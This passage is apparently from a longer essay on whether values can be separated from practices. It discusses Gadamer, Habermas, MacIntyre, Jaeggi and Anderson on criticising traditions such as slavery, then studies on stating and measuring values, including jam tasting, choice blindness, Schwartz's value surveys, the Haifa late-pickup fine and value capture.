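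The German philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer defended thinking from within a tradition in *Truth and Method* (1960). He argued that nobody reads a book or listens to another person without expectations, which he called prejudices. Someone who starts a novel guesses where it is going and corrects the guess when the words don't fit, and without the guess there would be nothing to correct. Gadamer also thought the Enlightenment had been unfair to authority. A patient who follows a doctor's advice is still using reason, having recognised that the doctor knows more.

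The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas agreed in 1967 that everyone starts inside a tradition, but objected that Gadamer had underestimated people's ability to reflect on it and reject parts of it. Pupils whose teacher can punish them can't easily tell whether they believe a lesson or fear the punishment. As adults, they can look back and ask which it was, and may then reject the lesson.

Habermas added that people use language to dominate as well as to understand one another. On the island, a visitor who learned the language perfectly would learn to call service an honour. *The traditional context of critique* (2016), a post on the blog Love of All Wisdom, quotes Habermas's conclusion that an interpreter who discovers how far ideas depend on such conditions has to turn to the critique of ideology, which explains how a belief came to serve the people in power. Habermas's model was psychoanalysis,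 in which a patient can't find out what is wrong just by talking, because the illness also distorts what the patient says. The analyst needs a theory of how the distortion arose.

Gadamer replied that Habermas was also criticising from within a tradition, since Europeans inherited their suspicion of authority, largely from the Enlightenment. Interpreters can also see power, because people talk about their wages and their masters. Gadamer particularly disliked the comparison with psychoanalysis. A patient asks the analyst for help, but nobody has asked the social critic to treat a whole society. A critic who regards fellow citizens as patients has stopped taking what they say seriously, even though the critic might be the one who is deluded.

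Gadamer argued persuasively that criticism starts from within a tradition. The British abolitionist Granville Sharp argued against slavery from the Bible and English law, which his opponents also revered. But Gadamer's reply doesn't help the visitor to the island, who needs to know whether the servants' agreement means anything when they have never been able to disagree. Misgeld, who writes from Habermas's side, concedes that Habermas had to adopt an interpreter's stance himself to identify his common ground with Gadamer.

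Habermas then looked for rules of argument that would apply in any tradition, for example that everyone affected may speak and nobody may use threats. First Things' *Habermas on Gadamer* says the difficulty is to specify these rules and show that they bind everyone who takes part. If he could do this, he could condemn the island because its servants have had no say. MacIntyre tried to explain criticism without such rules.

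### MacIntyre on traditions in crisis

MacIntyre's *Epistemological crises, dramatic narrative, and the philosophy of science* (1977) begins with ordinary people whose beliefs collapse. A man thinks his employers and colleagues value him highly, and they suddenly fire him. Another applies to join a club whose members he takes for close friends, and they vote to keep him out. Each has to find a new account of his past. A good one will explain both what was really going on and why the old account had seemed so convincing. Perhaps the colleagues were friendly because they were afraid of the man.

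MacIntyre thought that a whole tradition can go through a crisis like this. Its members find that they can't solve problems that matter by their own standards, and their attempts produce only more contradictions. People in another tradition may then solve the problems and explain why the first tradition was bound to fail at them. If so, members of the first tradition have reason, by their own standards, to accept that the second is better. MacIntyre's main example was Galileo, whose physics solved problems that medieval physicists couldn't, and explained why they had failed. MacIntyre used this example to argue against the view, which many readers took from Thomas Kuhn, that scientists can't rationally compare rival frameworks.

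The history of the Quakers in Pennsylvania fits this account fairly well. Many of them owned slaves in the early eighteenth century, although they refused to fight in wars. Critics within the group pointed out that traders got many of their captives from wars in Africa, so anyone who bought a slave was paying for war. The critics could also explain how decent Quakers had missed this, since the fighting was far away and the labour was profitable. In 1776 the Quakers' yearly meeting in Philadelphia told its members to free their slaves or leave.

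Other Protestants did not reach this conclusion for a long time. Ryrie (2022) describes many as deeply uneasy about the Atlantic slave trade, but says that for decades they thought it their duty to work with it because they couldn't wish it away. Refusing to have anything to do with it seemed eccentric, or even cowardly. People can evidently live with a contradiction for generations if they have a respectable reason to tolerate it.

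The islanders face no contradiction, because they want good harvests and honourable service and they have both. If a ship arrived, the visitors would have no failure to explain, or at least none that the islanders could recognise. MacIntyre could say that the islanders claim their beliefs about service are true and so might be wrong, but that possibility gives them no reason to think they are.

MacIntyre had another way to condemn the island. Lutz (2019), in *Narrative and the Rationality of Traditions*, distinguishes MacIntyre's account of how traditions compete from his commitment to one of them, the tradition of Aristotle and Thomas Aquinas. In *Dependent Rational Animals* (1999), MacIntyre argued that human beings start life dependent on others and need to learn to reason for themselves. The island's servants never get the chance to learn this. But this is a claim about what is good for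 human beings in general, and people can state it without mentioning any particular practice.

### Jaeggi on problems a society can't solve

The German philosopher Rahel Jaeggi wants to criticise whole forms of life, meaning clusters of connected practices such as the family or the market. In her view, people develop a form of life to solve problems, and critics can judge it by how well it solves them. She distinguishes this "immanent" criticism from internal criticism, which only holds people to standards they already profess. An internal critic might complain that an employer broke a contract. An immanent critic, following Marx, might say that a worker who must sign or go hungry lacks the freedom that contracts are supposed to give, even when everyone keeps their contracts. To solve that problem, people may have to change both the market and their idea of freedom.

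In *Précis*, a summary of her book *Progress and Regression*, Jaeggi (2025) gives the example of a farming society in a drought. People are starving, which is a first-order problem. If droughts come regularly and the society still builds no grain stores, it also has a second-order problem, because something in its institutions or beliefs stops it from responding. Jaeggi thinks a society makes progress when it overcomes second-order problems and regresses when it blocks the learning needed to overcome them. In her view, it matters most whether the society's members have "learned to learn".

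Jaeggi doesn't think people need to know where they are going. The engineers who built the first punch-card machines were solving the problem in front of them, not trying to invent the laptop, and other people then solved the problems that followed. Similarly, Jaeggi thinks that people find out what is good by making progress, and that they can recognise progress without an independent idea of the good.

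One difficulty is that a form of life also influences what its members regard as a problem. Islanders who think of service as an honour won't regard it as one. *Kritik von Lebensformen*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of an earlier book by Jaeggi, asks how people could then ever leave their form of life for a more rational one.

Jaeggi has more grounds for criticising the island than this suggests, because she considers the capacity to learn as well as the problems people have noticed. If the servants could not complain about a poisoned well, or nobody would listen, the island has a second-order problem even in a year when the water is clean. But the masters might be excellent learners who ask about the wells every month. Cotton planters in the American South learned a great deal from experience. They bred better plants, kept careful records of how much each person picked, and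 used what they learned to get more work out of their slaves.

Jaeggi would presumably say that the planters had shut out the experience that mattered most. Fuerstein (2025), in *Moral Progress as Liberal Hegemony*, argues that she can't say this without an independent standard. People call the growth of women's rights a learning process because they already believe women are entitled to those rights. Opponents of immigration also say they have learned from experience. Fuerstein thinks they are wrong and explains why by pointing to their factual and moral mistakes, because the way they reached their views doesn't show whether they are right.

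Fuerstein prefers a standard drawn from Dewey, which he calls deep satisfaction. A society improves when its members become more content with it on reflection, provided they are well informed, deliberate carefully and sympathise with one another. The servants' contentment fails this test because they have never been able to compare their lives with anything else. Fuerstein admits that his standard depends on equality and will tend to rank Western countries above many others on gender equality. Jaeggi wanted to avoid such rankings, but it is hard to see how she could condemn the island without ever making one.

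### Anderson on the abolition of slavery

Elizabeth Anderson has studied how people came to reject slavery. In the Prindle Institute for Ethics podcast *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018), she describes moral inquiry as finding out which principles people can agree to live by together. She thinks this takes experiments in living, and that philosophers can't do it alone. She also thinks power makes people biased, so the powerless need what she calls contention, which includes argument as well as petitions, strikes, boycotts and escapes that stop the powerful from carrying on as usual.

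Anderson argues against relying on pure reasoning partly by citing the French philosopher Nicolas de Condorcet, who accepted that slavery violated human rights. He demanded equal rights for women at once, but proposed to free slaves over decades. Tam recounts in *Why Moral Reasoning is Insufficient for Moral Progress* that Condorcet imagined people freed immediately would take revenge in mobs, and that during a gradual emancipation their former masters could teach them to use freedom responsibly. Anderson concludes that his privilege distorted his imagination. The contrast with his views on women supports her conclusion, though it is evidence about only one man.

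Anderson also argues that general principles settled little between abolitionists and slaveholders, because both sides accepted them. In 1822 Richard Furman, a Baptist minister in South Carolina, answered people who used the Golden Rule against slavery by writing that a father may want his son to obey him without having to obey his son.

Escapes provided better evidence. Slaveholders wrote volumes claiming that slaves were happier than wage workers in the North. Anderson points out that slaves continually escaped northwards, with no similar movement of free workers going south to become slaves. This is about as strong as evidence from behaviour gets, and it refutes the slaveholders' claim. It doesn't show by itself that the slaves' refusal mattered morally, but the slaveholders had implied that it did when they defended slavery by claiming that slaves were happy.

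The British campaign is Anderson's example of large-scale contention. It began in 1787, when a small group founded a society to abolish the slave trade. HistPhil's *New Works in the Field* (2023) describes how pamphlets, poems and sermons about the plantations spread through the country within a few years, while local groups flooded Parliament with petitions and people of every class gave up sugar. A conservative reaction to the French Revolution halted the campaign until it revived in the early nineteenth century. Parliament abolished the trade in 1807 and slavery in 1833. The University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up* retells the story Anderson used to open a lecture on the campaign. Though deeply religious, John Newton captained slave ships without moral scruples, and he came to look back on it with horror only after abolitionists had begun to challenge the trade.

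Tam agrees that the movement was decisive but doubts that it taught the British anything about morality. She argues that the public already knew slavery was evil but thought the trade necessary. Even the trade's defenders in Parliament avoided the moral question and talked about the economy. In her view, the campaigners succeeded by making the trade a matter of national honour. Newton may also have changed his mind before the campaign began. Most of those who signed petitions and boycotted sugar were white Britons, so the movement was hardly an inquiry in which slaves took part as equals. Former slaves such as Olaudah Equiano and Ottobah Cugoano wrote and campaigned, but they were a small minority.

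Tam's last point applies better to 1807 than to 1833. At the end of 1831 tens of thousands of slaves in Jamaica rose against their owners, and the revolt and the brutal reprisals gave the campaign in Britain new urgency. Her other points leave Anderson with a weaker but still interesting claim. If people knew that slavery was wrong and did nothing, then reasoning was enough to find the principle, but it took contention to make people act on it.

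Anderson's case is weaker as proof that contention leads people to the truth. In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, Brown traces the timing of the British campaign to the American Revolution and its aftermath, so the campaign might easily have started much later. Movements can also be reactionary. After the American Civil War, many white Southerners organised to stop black men from voting, and some refused to employ those who did. Anderson could answer that contention corrects bias only when it comes from people with less power. She also claims only that such methods deserve more confidence, not that their results must be true.

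Nobody on the island contests the practice, but Anderson wouldn't treat the servants' silence as consent. She could suggest an experiment, such as offering every servant land of their own and a boat. If most of them took it, the islanders would have learned something important. Even if they all stayed, they would be staying by choice, so the experiment would remove much of the injustice whatever the result. But a master would have a reason to try it only if he already thought the servants' wishes counted.

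### Conflicting practices and new situations

People also need a wider standard when practices conflict. Suppose a teacher discovers that her own son cheated in an exam. As a teacher she should report him, and as a mother she should stand by him. She can't work out from the standards of either practice how much the other should count. Perhaps she reports him and goes with him to the hearing, but to see that this is a good answer she has to think about what she owes him and the other students, not just about how to teach well or be a good mother.

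Sometimes the two sides do not even have words in common. *More about MacIntyre* (2006) retells MacIntyre's example of someone in Ireland in 1700 who is at home among both the native Irish and the English plantation owners. The Irish name for one town, Doire Colmcille, connects it with St Columba, while the English name, Londonderry, connects it with the settlers from London. Using either name suggests a view about whose town it is. Someone who knows both communities well can compare how each explains the conflict, as MacIntyre recommended for rival traditions, but neither community has to accept the result.

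New situations are less of a threat to the view that values can't be separated from practices, because people usually have an existing practice to draw on. By the 1960s, doctors could keep a patient's heart beating after the brain had permanently stopped working, but medicine had no settled standard for whether such a patient was alive. In 1968 a committee at Harvard proposed counting these patients as dead, partly to spare families and hospitals a useless burden and partly because uncertainty about death made it harder to obtain organs for transplants. The committee extended an old practice to a new case, but some of its reasons came from outside the care of the patient. Critics have argued ever since about whether the need for organs should have been one of them.

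### Where independent principles come from

People who think that values can be separated from practices can judge the island more easily. They can say that the arrangement is wrong because human beings should be free and the servants aren't. But they have to explain how they know that human beings should be free, and what freedom requires.

An island philosopher using reflective equilibrium might start from the judgement that service is an honour and arrive at the principle that everyone should do well in the station they were born to. Wide reflective equilibrium would require her to consider rival theories, but she may not have any on the island. Anderson has raised a similar problem about actual arguments over slavery, in which white abolitionists and slaveholders shared many authoritarian, biblical and racist premises. A stable, unjust practice can therefore mislead people whether or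 not they abstract values from it.

Even a correct principle may give little guidance in practice. When slaves in the British colonies became legally free, many white abolitionists expected them to go on growing sugar for wages. Instead, many grew their own food, worked shorter hours and spent more time with their families. According to Tam's summary of Anderson, the abolitionists took this as a sign that the freed people couldn't handle freedom. They had praised being one's own boss but didn't recognise it when they saw it. Anderson (2014), in *The Quest for Free Labor*, compares Haiti, Jamaica and the United States, and concludes that in all three the freed people's demands produced more freedom than many white abolitionists' arguments would have.

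A defender of abstraction can reply that how people learn a principle doesn't limit where it applies. The historian Adam Hochschild has suggested that Britons sympathised with slaves partly because they knew about the navy's press gangs, which seized men and sent them to sea. If so, people learned what was wrong with one practice and recognised the same wrong in another. Raz allowed something like this when he said a value can outgrow the practice that created it.

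Habermas's answer is unusual because he thinks his rules come from a practice everyone takes part in. Anyone who tries to convince another person by argument rather than force already treats that person as entitled to disagree. The island's masters argue with one another all the time, so they know the rules, but they could still say that they don't argue with servants. Habermas would have to show that this exclusion is a mistake about arguing and not merely a custom he dislikes, and he probably can't show that from the rules of argument alone.

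Anderson also starts with a general principle, that people should live by rules everyone can accept. Escapes and petitions are evidence against a practice only if it matters whether the people who escape or petition can accept it. As a pragmatist, she can treat the principle as something people have tested and might revise, but she has to rely on it while judging slavery.

### Which claims survive

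The objection is strongest against the insider claim. If only trained practitioners could tell what a practice's values require, the planters would have had final authority on how to treat slaves. The slaves were insiders too, and their testimony mattered so much because they knew more about plantations than their owners did. But many Britons who had never seen a plantation read that testimony and judged slavery correctly. The insider claim might still hold for skills such as telling when cane is ready to cut, but these have no bearing on whether slavery is right.

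The dependence claim can be defended only for some values. "Cruel" has to mean much the same on a plantation as in the navy, or nobody could have learned about cruelty in one from cruelty in the other. Philosophers who hold that every value belongs to a particular practice therefore can't explain this kind of criticism. The objection doesn't apply to those who make the claim only about values such as excellence in chess or opera, because nobody needs those values to condemn slavery.

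The no-rule claim isn't affected, because a critic can use the rule "never own another person" without having a complete moral code.

These cases slightly strengthen the loss claim. Condorcet had a correct principle but would have left people in slavery for decades. The founders of the British abolition society held the same principle but at first campaigned only against the slave trade, partly for tactical reasons. Cugoano, who had been kidnapped in West Africa as a boy and sold into slavery in Grenada, called in 1787 for an end to slavery itself.

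## What happens when people state or measure their values

Condorcet's case is weak evidence for the loss claim, since his privilege may explain his delay just as well as the abstractness of his principle does. Psychologists have tested the claim more directly by asking people to explain what they like, or to rate what matters to them, and then looking at what they choose. If the claim is true, people who work from a stated version of their values should choose worse than people who don't. But it is hard to find a standard of "worse" that both sides would accept.

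### Giving reasons for a taste

Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, compared 49 college students' ratings of strawberry jams with those of trained tasters. The students tried five jams that the tasters had rated from very good to very poor. Before giving their ratings, some students wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, while the others wrote about why they had chosen their degree subject. According to The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, the ratings of the students who wrote about their degrees had a correlation of 0.55 with the tasters' ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relation. For the students who analysed the jams, the correlation was only 0.11.

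In a second experiment, 243 students chose college courses. Some analysed their reasons first, and others rated every feature of every course, as a decision theorist might advise. Both groups' choices were further from expert opinion than those of students who did neither. Wilson and Schooler think analysing reasons drew attention to features that didn't matter much, while rating everything made the courses look more alike.

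Expert opinion is a doubtful standard, though. A student who enjoys a jam that experts hate hasn't made a mistake by eating it. For this reason, Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993), in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, used people's own later satisfaction as the standard. Forty-three women at the University of Virginia each looked at five posters: a Monet, a Van Gogh and three humorous ones, such as a cat on a rope with the caption "Gimme a Break". About half wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster. Each woman then privately chose one to take home. Of the 21 women who hadn't given reasons, 20 chose the Monet or the Van Gogh, compared with 14 of the 22 who had.

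About three weeks later, a different researcher phoned to ask whether they still had the poster, whether they had hung it up, how much they liked it and what they would sell it for. The women who had given reasons were less satisfied than the others, scoring −0.26 against 0.26 on a scale where 0 was roughly the average.

Wilson and colleagues suggest that it is easier to say what is good about a funny poster than what is good about a Monet. The women's written reasons fit this, with about twice as many good points as bad for the humorous posters, but not many more good points than bad for the paintings. The women then adopted the opinion their reasons implied, and some of them took a humorous poster home. After a few weeks, they had probably forgotten their reasons and gone back to their old taste, but they still had the poster.

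This is the kind of loss that the loss claim describes, but the study is better evidence that giving reasons lowered satisfaction than it is for this explanation of why. The researchers reached only six of the women who had given reasons and chosen a humorous poster. The women who gave reasons and still chose a painting were also less satisfied than those who chose one without giving reasons, although if the explanation is right, nothing had gone wrong with their choice.

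Training may make a difference. The drop in satisfaction was large among women who had taken few art courses and small among the rest, though with so few people this contrast could be chance. In an earlier study, Wilson and two other colleagues found that analysing reasons changed the political opinions of people who knew little about politics but not of those who knew a lot. If the pattern is real, people who know a practice well can put their reasons into words without being misled by them. That fits a mild version of the insider claim but is hard to reconcile with a strong version of the loss claim, because the people with the most practical knowledge seem to lose the least by stating their reasons. The MIT Press Reader also points out that expert tasters have a vocabulary for fine distinctions. The students' reasons therefore looked bad by the standard of people who were good at giving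 reasons.

There are other reasons to be cautious about the jam experiment. Most of the students tasted all five jams before giving reasons for any of their reactions, so they may have written about whatever they could still remember. Five students in an early version gave their reasons right after tasting each jam and agreed more closely with the experts, but five is too few to show much. In a teaching video based on the experiment, Mende-Siedlecki and Van Bavel say that people usually have no idea why they feel as they do, which goes well beyond the evidence.

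Later research has given little support to the related idea that people choose better when they don't think about the choice at all. In one early experiment, 60 per cent of participants picked the best of four imaginary cars after solving anagrams, compared with 25 per cent of those who spent the time thinking about the cars. In a later experiment with almost 400 people, about 60 per cent chose the best option whether or not they had spent the time thinking about it.

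Wilson and colleagues did not object to all reflection. They expected no harm from explaining why one likes a can opener, because the reasons that come to mind are probably the real ones. Their experiments don't settle whether this is also true of kindness, or whether people's reasons for valuing it are harder to identify, like their reasons for liking a Monet. The experiments do suggest that the change Charles Taylor expected when people put a value into words may wear off within weeks, at least for posters.

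### Defending answers they never gave

In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, a Swedish team used a trick from stage magic to study moral values more directly (Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, 2012). They stopped 160 people in a park and asked them to rate, from 1 to 9, how much they agreed with 12 statements. About half rated general principles, such as that protecting people's personal integrity matters more than promoting their welfare. The others rated statements about current issues, such as whether the state should monitor email on a large scale to fight crime and terrorism.

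The researchers had printed some of the statements on a slip of paper that stuck to the back of the clipboard when the person turned the page, revealing the same statements with their meaning reversed. Someone who had strongly agreed that the state should be forbidden to monitor email then read aloud a statement that it should be permitted, with their own mark for strong agreement beside it. The researchers asked each person to explain three answers, including two to reversed statements.

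People corrected only about half of the reversed answers, and 69 per cent of them failed to correct at least one. Many then argued for the reversed opinion. Three judges read transcripts of the explanations without knowing the original answers. For 53 per cent of participants, all three agreed that the person had argued for the opposite of their first opinion at least once. Even when people had marked the very end of the scale, they missed almost a third of the reversals.

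Participants corrected 44 per cent of the reversed principles and 50 per cent of the reversed issues, which was not a reliable difference overall. Hall and colleagues had expected participants to be easier to fool about principles, as they should be if people are less committed to abstract statements than to specific ones. The exception was people who called themselves politically active, who were more likely to catch a reversed issue than a reversed principle. A defender of practice would predict this, since these people had probably argued about the issues before, but it is a single result from a small subgroup.

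The participants may also have noticed more than they admitted. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) reports two experiments with 64 people in all, who chose between pictures and then sometimes saw the one they had rejected. With colour photographs, they objected to 56 per cent of the switches at the time but identified 84 per cent afterwards. Their pupils also widened at switches they hadn't mentioned. With black-and-white faces, they identified only 43 per cent afterwards. This is a serious objection to experiments with pictures, but it probably applies less to the moral survey, because Hall and colleagues also asked people afterwards whether anything had seemed wrong, and few reported a switch they hadn't already corrected.

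Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, tried the method in Argentina during the 2015 presidential election. In street interviews, 56 people noticed 40 per cent of the switched answers. More than 3,000 people finished an online version, and those who saw switched answers accepted 55 per cent of them. But they were less confident in the switched answers than in their real ones, even when they accepted the switch.

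The researchers then told people that their answers put them closer to the candidate they opposed. None of those interviewed in the street changed their voting intention. Online, 5 per cent did, against 3.9 per cent of a control group whose answers the researchers had not changed, a difference that could easily be due to chance. An earlier Swedish experiment had shifted voting intentions, and McKay, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *I once was blind*, report using the same trick to shift religious attitudes. So how deep the effect goes seems to depend on what people are committed to and how strongly.

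These results are a reason to distrust a single answer on a form, whether abstract or concrete. They also make people's approval of their cards in moral graph elicitation less impressive. They are much weaker evidence that people have no stable values to state, because most of the Argentine voters knew whom they supported.

### Measuring values in general terms

One remedy for careless answers is to ask each person many questions and average the results. The Israeli psychologist Shalom Schwartz has developed surveys of this kind since the 1980s, and they provide the best evidence that people hold values that a researcher can describe without mentioning any practice. Schwartz, in *Basic Human Values*, identifies ten values that he says people in all cultures recognise. They form a circle, so the last value in this table comes next to the first:

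| Value | What people who hold it want |
|---|---|
| Universalism | Tolerance, and protection for all people and for nature |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people close to them |
| Tradition | Respect for the customs of their culture or religion |
| Conformity | To avoid upsetting others or breaking social rules |
| Security | Safety and stability |
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources |
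| Achievement | Success by the standards of their society |
| Hedonism | Pleasure |
| Stimulation | Excitement and novelty |
| Self-direction | To think and act independently |

In the most widely used surveys, respondents judge how much imaginary people are like them, and don't have to define or rank "benevolence". *Domains of Everyday Creativity and Personal Values* describes a recent version with 57 short portraits of people who each care about something, three for each of the 19 narrower values into which Schwartz (2012) and his colleagues divided the original ten. Respondents rate each portrait from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me").

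Some people say that nearly every portrait is like them, so researchers usually subtract a person's average rating from each of their scores. Suppose Ana gives benevolence 6 and power 4, and her average over all the portraits is 5. Ben gives benevolence 5 and power 3, and his average is 4. Both then score +1 for benevolence and −1 for power, so they have the same priorities even though Ana gave higher ratings throughout.

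The circle comes from comparing the scores of many people. Researchers calculate how strongly each pair of values correlates, then place the values on a flat map so that those with the highest correlations are nearest each other. People who give high priority to stimulation tend to give high priority to self-direction and low priority to conformity and security. Schwartz explains this by the conflicts people face when they act. It is hard to seek adventure while keeping everything safe, or to get ahead of other people while putting their welfare first. Schwartz (2022) holds that people everywhere experience both conflicts.

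Researchers have used the surveys in more than 80 countries and keep finding the same broad pattern. The average ranking of values is also similar in most societies, with benevolence near the top and power near the bottom. This would be surprising if values existed only inside particular practices, because a Finnish teacher and a Ghanaian farmer share few practices. The survey's statements evidently mean something similar to both of them.

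The finer details hold up less well. In 2012, Holger Steinmetz and colleagues pooled 318 studies and sorted the countries into eight clusters. In two of them, the values clearly didn't form the circle. *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population* describes earlier attempts to confirm the theory in China as inconsistent.

Countries' average scores are also hard to compare. If people in one country are readier to say "very much like me" when a portrait praises obedience, their average for conformity will be higher even if they care about it no more than people elsewhere do. *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test* reviews studies of a short survey used across Europe. These studies could separate only seven values, because some neighbouring ones merged. The seven were related to people's answers in the same way in each country,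 but the studies couldn't establish that the same score meant the same level of concern. The evidence for the circle of values is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any ranking of countries by how kind or selfish their people are.

The scores also predict some of what people do. In one of Schwartz's experiments, Israeli students divided money between themselves and a student they didn't know. Those who prioritized benevolence tended to choose the cooperative division, and those who prioritized power tended not to. The strongest correlations were a little under 0.4, which leaves about five sixths of the variation in behaviour unexplained but is respectable for a questionnaire that didn't mention money or games.

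Anat Bardi and Schwartz (2003) compared people's values with how often they acted on them. The link was strong for tradition and stimulation, moderate for several others, including power and universalism, and weak for benevolence, conformity, security and achievement. Bardi and Schwartz suspected that social norms explained the weak links. If everyone in an office is expected to help a colleague with a heavy box, people who care little about kindness will help too, so a survey of their values won't predict who helps. A setting's norms may therefore predict ordinary kindness better than how kind people want to be.

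These surveys measure more than words, since their results recur in very different societies and predict behaviour in situations the questions never described. This is hard to explain if the dependence claim is true of every value. But the surveys record how much people care about benevolence, and two nurses with the same high score can still disagree about whether to tell a frightened patient the truth. A Catholic and a Hindu may likewise both score highly for tradition while following different customs. The surveys therefore show that people can abstract a value well enough to compare it with other values, but they don't test whether people can decide what to do from the abstract version alone.

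### Putting a price on being late

The loss claim is about guiding action, so it matters what happens when people begin to act on a measure. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini reported an experiment at ten day-care centres in Haifa. Parents were supposed to collect their children by four o'clock, but some came late, and a teacher had to stay behind. After four weeks of observation, six centres introduced a fine of ten shekels, about three dollars, for each child whose parent was more than ten minutes late. The other four changed nothing.

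At the six centres, late collections rose over the next few weeks to roughly twice their earlier level. They stayed at that level after the centres dropped the fine in the seventeenth week. There was no such rise at the other four centres.

On the usual interpretation, parents had thought of the teacher's extra time as a favour that a decent person doesn't abuse. The fine turned it into a service they could buy for less than the cost of an hour's babysitting. If so, the centres weakened parents' sense of obligation by making the norm definite, and couldn't restore it by dropping the fine.

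Gneezy and Rustichini considered another explanation. Before the fine, parents didn't know what would happen if they were late too often, and some may have feared that the centre would turn their child away. Parents could infer from the small fine that nothing worse would happen. In that case, the fine removed a fear rather than changing what the parents valued. The experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations because nobody measured what the parents cared about before and after the fine.

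Fines and charges often work as their designers intend. When Ireland began charging 15 cents for plastic bags in 2002, shoppers cut their use by more than 90 per cent. The economist Samuel Bowles has suggested that a publicity campaign helped, because people took the charge as a reminder not to litter the countryside rather than as permission to litter for 15 cents. A day-care centre's fine for late collections might have worked better if the centre had explained how they affected its teachers' evenings.

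### Value capture

The American philosopher C. Thi Nguyen uses the term "value capture" for what happens when someone with rich and subtle values enters a setting that offers a simplified version of them, usually a number, and the simplified version takes over their reasoning. For example, a man might buy a step counter because he wants to be healthy, but a year later care more about reaching ten thousand steps than about his health, and walk on a sore ankle to reach them.

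Nguyen thinks institutions have good reasons to simplify. A teacher's comments on an essay make sense to someone who knows the student, the course and the question. A university can't add up ten thousand sets of comments, so it asks for a grade, which an employer who has never met the teacher can use. Nguyen draws on the historian Theodore Porter, who argued that numbers are easy to use in different settings because people have removed whatever takes local knowledge to understand. Removing that detail makes the grade useful to the employer but a poor guide for the student, who needs to know what was wrong with the essay.

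He also objects to taking one's values ready-made. People normally adjust their idea of a good life as they find out what suits them, but they can't adjust a measure that an institution has fixed for everyone. Ruth's hour for ten kilometres was such a measure, and she didn't question it until an injury made her.

One of Nguyen's main examples is the *U.S. News & World Report* ranking of American law schools. The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder interviewed students and staff about the ranking and found that many applicants took it to show which school was best, instead of asking which school suited the kind of lawyer they wanted to be. Schools spent more on attracting applicants with high test scores, and some gave their own graduates temporary jobs to improve their employment figures.

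This behaviour is value capture only if the person comes to believe that rising in the ranking is what makes a school good. A dean who hires graduates to improve a statistic may despise the ranking and be trying only to protect the school. That dean behaves worse than before but still has the same values. Espeland and Sauder's interviews suggest that value capture did happen to some people, but nobody has a good estimate of how many.

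People can also take up a simple goal without being captured by it. In his book about games, Nguyen admires players' ability to care intensely about winning for an evening and then stop. A student who gets up early for a month to raise a grade may be doing much the same thing. The risk of capture is greater with grades and salaries than with chess, because people can't forget a grade or a salary the way they can forget the result of a game.

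### When practitioners need a measure

Defenders of measurement can point out that practised judgement also has failings, which the people exercising it are often the last to notice. In 1997 Christine Wennerås and Agnes Wold examined how the Swedish Medical Research Council awarded fellowships to young scientists. They had to go to court to see the reviewers' scores. The reviewers were experienced scientists judging competence in their own field, so if insiders judge best, they should have been the best people to do it.

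Wennerås and Wold compared the scores with the applicants' publications, giving more weight to papers in frequently cited journals. By this measure, a woman had to be about two and a half times as productive as the average man to get the same competence score. Applicants with a connection to someone on the committee also did better, even though that person took no part in scoring them. The reviewers presumably believed they were recognising good science, but a crude count of papers revealed a bias that their own sense of excellence had hidden. When Ulf Sandström and Martin Hällsten studied applications from 2004, women were no longer at a disadvantage, but applicants with connections were still favoured.

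A bad measure also doesn't show that no good one exists. A single ranking of law schools weights each factor the same way for everybody. A student could instead look up each school's fees, how many of its graduates pass the bar exam and how many become public defenders, and decide how much each one matters to her. She would lose less that way, though she would still need some idea of what a good legal education is to know which figures to look up.

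Measuring scientists' work can help or harm, depending on how people use the measure. Wennerås and Wold, who were outsiders, used one to check a committee's judgement, and it was useful for that. The same kind of figure became harmful when committees used it in place of judgement and scientists, including young ones, began choosing topics and journals to improve their numbers. By 2012 so many committees were judging scientists by the journals they published in that a group of editors and publishers, meeting in San Francisco, drafted a declaration asking them to stop.
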